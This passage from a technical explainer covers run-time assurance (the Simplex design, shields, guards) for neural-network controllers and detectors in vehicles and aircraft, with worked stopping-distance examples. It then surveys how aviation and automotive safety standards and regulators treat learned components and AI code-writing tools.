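where P is the share of harmless addresses that reach the threshold and B is the backup's own false-alarm rate. If P is 0.5% and B is 0.8%, the total is about 1.3%. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) defines this rate relative to a distribution of queries, so it can rise when people start visiting different sites. The guarantee against misses also disappears if somebody retrains the function and forgets to rebuild the backup.

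The method works because the builder can list every address the function must not miss. The detector needs a different kind of protection, because nobody can list every runway image that contains a deer.

### The Simplex design

*GURU* (2026) credits the Simplex design to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In this design, an unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. There is also a simpler, verified fallback, and a switching rule determines which of the two is in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the main controller. For example, a network may drive a car across a city while the fallback can only brake.

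The switching rule has to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no controller can now prevent the crash. Call a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, can prevent an accident from then on. At regular intervals, the guard applies this rule:

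- If every state that the network's command could lead to before the next check is recoverable, the command goes through.
- Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The proof uses a loop invariant, as a proof of binary search does. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the guard lets the network's command through, the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. If the fallback takes over, it keeps the system recoverable by definition. The system is therefore recoverable at every check. The proof holds whatever the network outputs, even random numbers, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

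Engineers also call this run-time assurance. The unverified controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system that the Air Force had begun installing in 2014 detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

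### When the guard must brake

Take a driverless bus travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h). Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared, and they take 0.2 seconds to respond. Its stopping distance is

15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 25.5 metres

A guard that waits until an obstacle is 25.5 metres away may brake too late, because it checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds. If the network accelerates the bus at 2 metres per second squared until the next check, the bus covers 1.51 metres and reaches 15.2 metres a second, a speed from which it needs 26.14 metres to stop. The guard must therefore act whenever an obstacle is closer than 27.65 metres. If the sensor can overestimate distances by half a metre, the guard must act whenever the measured distance is less than 28.15 metres.

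| Change to the example | Distance at which the guard must act |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7 m |
| Half the speed | 8.2 m |
| Brakes respond after 1 second | 39.8 m |
| Brakes half as strong | 50.8 m |

The guard also has to detect the obstacle at that distance. If it can reliably detect obstacles only up to a distance D, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking rate and L is the delay. This version leaves out the time between checks.

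*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this formula to a simulated car. A driving system based on neural networks steered the car, and a guard checked for obstacles that the networks had missed. The guard used a conventional geometric algorithm and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The algorithm reports an obstacle where the surface between neighbouring beams rises steeply enough. The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to be detected. Bansal and colleagues used the angles of the beams to calculate the minimum detectable height at each distance.

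With their settings, the algorithm is certain to find an object 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a car, up to about 21 metres away. With braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the speed limit is 17.7 metres per second. The assumed delay looks too short, because they measured worst-case computing times of 38 and 10 milliseconds for the two parts of the guard. Together, these would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

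Their theorem states that below the speed limit, the guard prevents every collision with a stationary obstacle of at least the stated height that the network has missed. It depends on several assumptions:

- The lidar works, its errors stay within a known bound, and the guard knows how far it can see in the current weather.
- The obstacle is wide enough, and not so close that it lies below the beams.
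- The brakes work, and messages inside the car arrive on time.
- The later steps of the algorithm, which group points and remove noise, do not discard the obstacle. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground.

In the simulations, the guarded car with a missed obstacle did as well below the speed limit as a car that braked from the start, but it had more collisions above the limit. The researchers also ran the algorithm on recorded lidar data from real roads, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. After inspecting them by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had found but split in two, which left no misses. The rule of three would put the miss rate below 0.04%, but many of these obstacles are the same vehicle in successive scans, so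 the real bound is weaker.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that the network fails to detect. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes if the network misses the deer, but releases the brakes once the network detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and the guard cannot compare the two.

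### Shielding

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. A shield is a guard that replaces the controller's unsafe actions during training, during operation, or both. Simplex uses the same idea.

Suppose a vehicle moves along a row of squares towards a barrier. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves forward by that number of squares. To build the shield, a program first marks every collision as unsafe. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield permits only actions that lead to unmarked states. For a vehicle moving at speed 3, this gives:

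| Free squares ahead | Speeds the shield permits |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 6 to 9 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 |
| 0 to 2 | None, since a collision is unavoidable |

A shielded vehicle that starts in an unmarked state never reaches the last row. The learning procedure can search the permitted speeds for the one that earns the most reward.

A guard that is too strict can slow down learning. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026), a small drone flew through a narrowing artificial canyon in a laboratory while its neural-network controller was still learning. Before each action, the guard calculated every position the drone could reach in the next few steps, assuming air disturbances up to a set limit. It permitted the action only if none of those positions touched a wall and the drone could get back to where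 it was. Otherwise a conventional controller took over, and the network skipped that step of its training.

With fixed worst-case limits on the disturbances, the guard classified only 25% of the network's actions in the canyon as safe. When it learned the limits from recent measurements, the share rose to 63%. In both cases, the conventional controller took over for the remaining actions.

But the learned limits weaken the guarantee. They cover three standard deviations on either side of the predicted average, which leaves out 0.27% of a normal distribution. At 50 steps a second, a disturbance would exceed the limits about every seven seconds if disturbances are independent. Most of these would be harmless, but the proof does not cover them. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also note that the method can't handle a sudden push. They flew each version five times, and even five flights without an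 accident would show only that the accident rate is below about 45%.

### Guards on a taxiway and in the air

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft taxiing system, built by the aerospace company Collins, that is similar to the runway example. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and steer the aircraft. The guard estimates the same distance separately, normally with GPS. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, the guard uses a conventional program that looks for the painted line, and if both are unavailable, it uses motion sensors. The guard can order the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary halts on the runway.

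To test the guard, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The guard intervened in both demonstrations to keep the aircraft safe, but Cofer does not say how many times. The guard checks the aircraft's position, which it can measure without the network, so it would not stop the aircraft for an obstacle such as a deer.

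A guard can make a weak controller more useful as well as safer. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller succeeded in 6 or 7 of 36 attempts at one of five missions without a shield, and in 19 or 20 with one. On average, the shield made the drone hold its position 2.4 times per mission, nudged it twice and backed it away 0.9 times. Even with the shield, the controller completed only 94 of 180 attempts across all five missions.

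A low intervention rate is harder to interpret. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into run-time checks for simulated robots, and its guards intervened at most 0.5% of the time. This could mean that the robots rarely broke the rules or that the guards missed most violations. The guard's own software recorded the violations in the main tests, and only an experiment on pouring liquids had an independent check.

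American government laboratories have also tested guarded drones. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which the guard runs independently of an autopilot that has no safety assurance of its own. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes tests in which neural networks steered drones, standing in for spacecraft, around an object to inspect it.

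### When the guard has the same blind spot

A guard needs a property it can check. Goodloe points out in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a run-time check can establish whether an aircraft is inside a permitted area, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird. A guard for the runway detector likewise cannot check the label on an image, so it needs its own evidence about what is on the runway, such as lidar readings.

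Some guards instead check whether the network is operating in the conditions it was built for. The National Academies warn that these checks often use learned components too, and then make errors of their own. A network trained to detect unfamiliar objects may not use the features that make a new object unfamiliar. Engineers cannot fully test for this before deployment because they have no examples of objects that nobody expected.

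A fault in an earlier stage of processing can also affect a guard. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the guarantee fails if the guard uses any output that the network's obstacle detector also depends on. If one program prepares the images for both, an error in that program can make both miss the same obstacle.

Some conditions affect both the network and the guard, even when their sensors and software are separate, so engineers cannot multiply the two failure rates to get the system's failure rate. The same is true of detectors that vote. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 1,000, and half of those misses happen in fog so thick that the lidar fails too. The system then misses at least one obstacle in 2,000, however reliable the guard is in clear weather. A deer hidden behind a rise is invisible to both the camera and the lidar, and a thin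 strip of metal on the runway may be too low for the guard's algorithm to find.

### When stopping is not safe

The proof for Simplex assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state, and for some tasks there may be no such state. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an airliner on its take-off run at 70 metres a second, braking at 3 metres per second squared, needs 817 metres. If the detector reports an obstacle 600 metres ahead and the crew brakes, the aircraft will hit it at 36 metres a second, so the crew may do better to take off over it. The choice between braking and taking off depends on the obstacle, the remaining runway and the aircraft's weight, so the fallback is no longer simple. Cofer lists the decision to abandon a take-off among the further problems for run-time assurance, and asks whether engineers can always design a guard and a fallback that are easier to verify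 than the network.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop. The F-16's fallback worked because climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe for a while. But the aircraft still has to land, and a system that relies on a camera for landing would need another way to land if the camera failed. Even on the ground, stopping is not always safe for a taxiing aircraft, because another aircraft may be about to land on the same runway.

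### The cost of false alarms

A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the bus brakes needlessly about every 2.8 hours. If the network makes a dangerous mistake only once in 10,000 hours, the guard will stop the bus needlessly about 3,600 times for every necessary stop. Some of the needless stops may cause accidents, for instance if the vehicle behind is too close.

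The guard could wait for two alarms in a row before braking. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce needless stops to about one in 32 years. But a misleading reflection may last for several checks, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays braking by 0.1 seconds, so the guard has to add the 1.5 metres the bus travels in that time to its safety distance.

The 2026 experiments by Bansal and colleagues show how much a cautious guard can disrupt driving. In a driving simulator, they made the network miss an obstacle and ran each test ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a guard and always stopped safely with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car completed its route all ten times without the guard but only once with it, because the guard braked so often.

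The researchers then let the guard use the network's estimate of where the lanes were. For obstacles in the next lane, this version usually eased off the throttle instead of braking, and it completed seven routes out of ten. They argue that the guarantee still holds, because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection, and a car needs correct lane detection anyway. But the same network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so a single cause could make both wrong. The guard might then treat an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane. The guarantee does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the lane estimate is correct.

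### People as the fallback

Many systems rely on a person to take over when the learned component fails. If the supervisor of the driverless bus needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, the bus covers 75 metres in that time, and its stopping distance rises from 25.5 metres to 97.5. To stop within the original 25.5 metres, it would have to travel at no more than about 4.7 metres a second (17 km/h).

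A supervisor who rarely has to act may also stop paying attention. In March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's perception system kept reclassifying the pedestrian, which led it to ignore her. American accident investigators found that the operator, who was there to take over, had been looking at a phone. In the F-16 incident, the instructor saw the dive and radioed "recover" three times, but the student was unconscious. The automatic system took over at the same time as the third call.

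An automatic fallback can give people the time they need to assess a situation. Once the guard has stopped the bus, a supervisor can look at the camera image for a minute before deciding whether the object ahead is a plastic bag.

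## What safety standards ask of learned components

A guard, a proof or a test result helps get an aircraft into service only if a regulator accepts it as evidence. Regulators compare evidence with published standards, and most software standards predate learned components. These older standards assume that people write down what a program should do and then write code that does it.

### How severity determines the evidence

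The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, published in 2011. Engineers first work out what could happen if a function failed. The worst plausible effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. One objective is to show that the code complies with the detailed design.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
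|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a significant reduction in safety margins | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount of the code |

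A detector's level depends on its job. If an aircraft at take-off speed relies on the detector alone, a missed obstacle could kill everyone on board, which suggests level A. If the detector only warns a pilot who is already watching the runway, engineers might be able to justify level C or D.

The last column concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and the aircraft is moving", three tests are enough at level A. In one, both conditions are true and the aircraft brakes. In each of the others, a different condition is false and the aircraft does not brake. The tests come from the requirements, so if they leave some code unused, that code may do something the requirements don't call for.

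Aviation rules set failure rates for whole functions, including the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, but DO-178C does not assign a rate to software at any level. No test could confirm that a program meets the target. Regulators rely instead on how carefully the program was developed, and the industry's safety record supports this approach. The National Academies calculate from 2022 figures that a person could fly on a jet airliner every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

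The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs, as Airbus had already done for some of the A380's software. The proof method must be sound, its notation must be precisely defined, and the developers must justify every assumption. They must also show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. Some tests on the real hardware are still required. These conditions cover much of a proof's trusted base.

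### Demands that a trained network cannot meet

At levels A to C, developers must trace source code to detailed requirements, and those requirements to the function's purpose. In the binary search, the instruction that lowers "high" traces to the requirement to discard positions that cannot hold the key, but a weight of 0.0317 in the fourth layer of the runway detector does not trace to any requirement about obstacles. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides about a draft standard for learned components, identifies this lack of traceability as one of the main gaps in current certification.

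The code that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply inputs by weights, and developers can still trace it to a mathematical description of the trained network. But they can't trace that description to the detector's purpose, because nobody designed the individual weights to detect anything.

Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help either. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree. A single test, such as one photograph of an empty runway, can therefore reach 100% coverage. Some researchers ask instead for tests that activate every unit, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

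DO-333 doesn't solve the problem, because a proof needs a requirement to prove. Developers might get credit under it for proving properties like those of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, provided the verifier accounts for rounding. Goodloe recommends concentrating on applications of this kind, where engineers already know how to write a checkable specification.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with a similar case. Collins Aerospace had built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins and the FAA agreed on how the network's design, training data and test results could serve as evidence. The old algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any test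 input, which no algorithm can do for runway images.

### Attempts to fill the gap

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is furthest along with general rules. Its March 2024 guidance further developed its earlier idea of "learning assurance", which extends the usual development checks to data and training. EASA first proposed rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on September 10 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular fields, such as airports. In June 2026, EASA proposed guidance that would also cover reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

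SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, formed a joint committee in 2019. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, then started work on a standard to be called both ARP6983 and ED-324. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of December 31. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

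ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements two older standards, one on faults in a vehicle's electronics and one on systems that work as designed but meet a situation they cannot handle. *Mitigating AI/ML Risks in Safety-Critical Software*, an article by the software vendor LDRA, describes the draft standard as covering the properties and risk factors that lead AI to perform badly or malfunction.

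ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, applies to all industries but contains no binding requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods that are already available, but no adequate methods are known for Class III. A network checked on all its inputs could plausibly belong to Class I, while the runway detector belongs to Class II at best. ISO and IEC intend to follow the report with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification containing requirements, which they were still drafting in 2025.

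Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is legally binding but much less specific. Providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also take measures against adversarial examples where these are a relevant threat. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws. But the Act requires the European Commission to take these duties into account when it makes new rules under those laws, which is partly why EASA wrote its 2025 proposal.

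The Act's rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the Act and the aviation regulation, including postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

The five approaches treat errors, guards and the most critical functions differently:

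| Approach | Does it accept an error rate? | Does it demand a guard? | Does it exclude the most critical functions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Yes, at a specified level of performance | Only if the other evidence leaves too much risk | Yes, levels A and B |
| Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | Yes, at set thresholds | It leaves this to the safety assessment of the whole system | Yes, levels A and B |
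| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, if the developer can justify it | Only if the safety argument depends on one | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | It sets no limit | It describes guards as one option | No, but it has a class for technology that nobody can yet assess |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, if "appropriate" | It mentions backups as one option | No |

### What counts as correct

According to the SAE and EUROCAE slides, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its required error rate. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 would then be correct under a requirement of at most one in 500. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets that requirement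 would take about 1,500 independent obstacle images without a miss. Under DO-178C, a single wrong output that violates a requirement is a defect, which the developers have to fix or justify.

The FAA also expects statistical evidence, including the expected error and the confidence in that figure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. EASA asks for a numerical limit on how badly a network could perform on new data. This is hard to provide because the general formulas from learning theory often give limits too loose to be useful for large networks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

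EASA and the committee agree on level C as the ceiling for aircraft, but they disagree about air traffic control, where software has its own scale of assurance levels. The draft standard would allow level 3 on that scale, which EASA's 2024 guidance excludes.

It is less clear whether a guard could get a learned component past the ceiling. Aviation's guidelines for whole systems sometimes let engineers develop one of two independent components to level C if the other meets level A and both would have to fail to cause an accident. A level C detector with a level A guard might then take part in a function whose failure would be catastrophic. This would suit the Simplex design. But EASA allows no reduction in level for the parts inside a learned component, and Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret this strictly to mean that a network cannot get a lower level merely because it belongs to a larger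 system.

### Tools that write or check code

The rules for AI-written code are older and more settled, because developers have long used programs to generate and check other programs. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has separate categories for AI that runs in the finished system and AI used only during development. Under DO-178C, the objectives for a program are the same whether a person or a language model writes it.

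A tool needs approval of its own, called qualification, if developers use it to replace or reduce a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, with 1 the strictest. The level depends on what the tool could get wrong and on the level of the aircraft software:

| Possible mistake | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It puts an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
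| It misses an error, and its result also justifies skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It misses an error, but its result justifies skipping nothing else | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a language model writes a level A braking program and the developers review and test it as thoroughly as they would a colleague's work, the model needs no qualification. If they want to skip those checks, the model needs qualification at level 1, which is about as demanding as level A itself. The model would fail qualification for much the same reasons as the runway detector, since nobody can trace its weights to requirements either. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) likewise said that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified, but that otherwise they need it in proportion to the risk.

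These rules fit the generate-and-check pattern well. A proof checker can miss an error in the program but cannot introduce one, so it needs only level 4 or 5, even for the most critical software. Developers would still have to show that the checker is sound, and after the summer of 2026 a regulator would probably ask which of Lean's known bugs affect the version they used.

Independence may be harder to achieve. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require someone other than the author to check the work. If the same language model writes the program, its contracts and its tests, one misreading of a standard can affect all three, as it did in the SSH code from the secunet project. It is safest for people to write or review the requirements and to take at least some tests from another source.

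Despite its proof, the AI-written zlib would face other obstacles in an aircraft. Goodloe notes that developers of critical software usually avoid recursion and allocating memory while a program runs, to limit the resources it uses. Lean programs normally rely on both, and on a runtime that has not been proved correct. SPARK, the language used in the secunet project, is a better fit because it was designed for critical software.

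Car makers follow similar rules under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Developers consider whether a tool's mistake could lead to a dangerous fault and how likely they are to notice the mistake. If they would almost certainly notice it, the tool needs no qualification.

### Should critical systems use learned components at all?

Parnas would keep heuristics out of critical functions unless their mistakes cannot affect the result. The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, takes a similar position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It calls "black box" systems unsuitable for uses such as aircraft and air traffic control, and insists that people remain the only decision-makers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, has a narrower exclusion, advising against using AI to correct faults at the top three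 of its four safety levels.

EASA replies in its 2026 paper that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. If regulators exclude the runway detector, they leave the job to a pilot, who may also miss a deer at dusk. The National Academies accept that learned perception will never be perfect and conclude that engineers should design the rest of the system to allow for its errors.

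EASA calls its exclusion of levels A and B temporary and plans to review it after gaining experience. But experience at level C will not be enough to justify level A. A million hours without a dangerous failure would show only that the failure rate is below about three per million hours, a bound 3,000 times the target for catastrophic failures.

Nobody has demonstrated that conventional level A software meets the target either. This is a weaker defence of learned components than it first appears, because tracing, reviews and proofs give engineers some reason to believe that a conventional program has no dangerous fault at all. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing this of a runway detector.

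Another approach is to accept a learned component if it causes less harm than the present alternative. Meyer applies this standard to image analysis. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted it in 2017, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a stricter comparison than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive tired or drunk.

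The comparison also has to include any change in people's behaviour. Suppose pilots miss one obstacle in 1,000, and a new detector misses one in 100. If their misses are independent, the two together miss one in 100,000. But if the pilots come to rely on the detector and overlook half of the obstacles it misses, the two together miss one in 200, five times as many as the pilots did alone. Even an overall improvement may be unfair if the remaining accidents harm different people, for instance because the detector works worst at small airports with many animals.

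The remaining approach requires developers, whatever technology they use, to present a structured argument called a safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, takes this approach, and ISO/PAS 8800 also relies on a safety case. Developers divide a claim such as "the aircraft will not hit an obstacle while taxiing" into smaller claims about the detector, the guard, the brakes and the speed limit. They give evidence for each smaller claim and explain why together they support the main one. A reviewer can challenge any step, for example by asking whether fog could disable the detector and the guard together.

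This allows developers to combine proofs, error rates and guards, but a well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the accident, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to show there were none.
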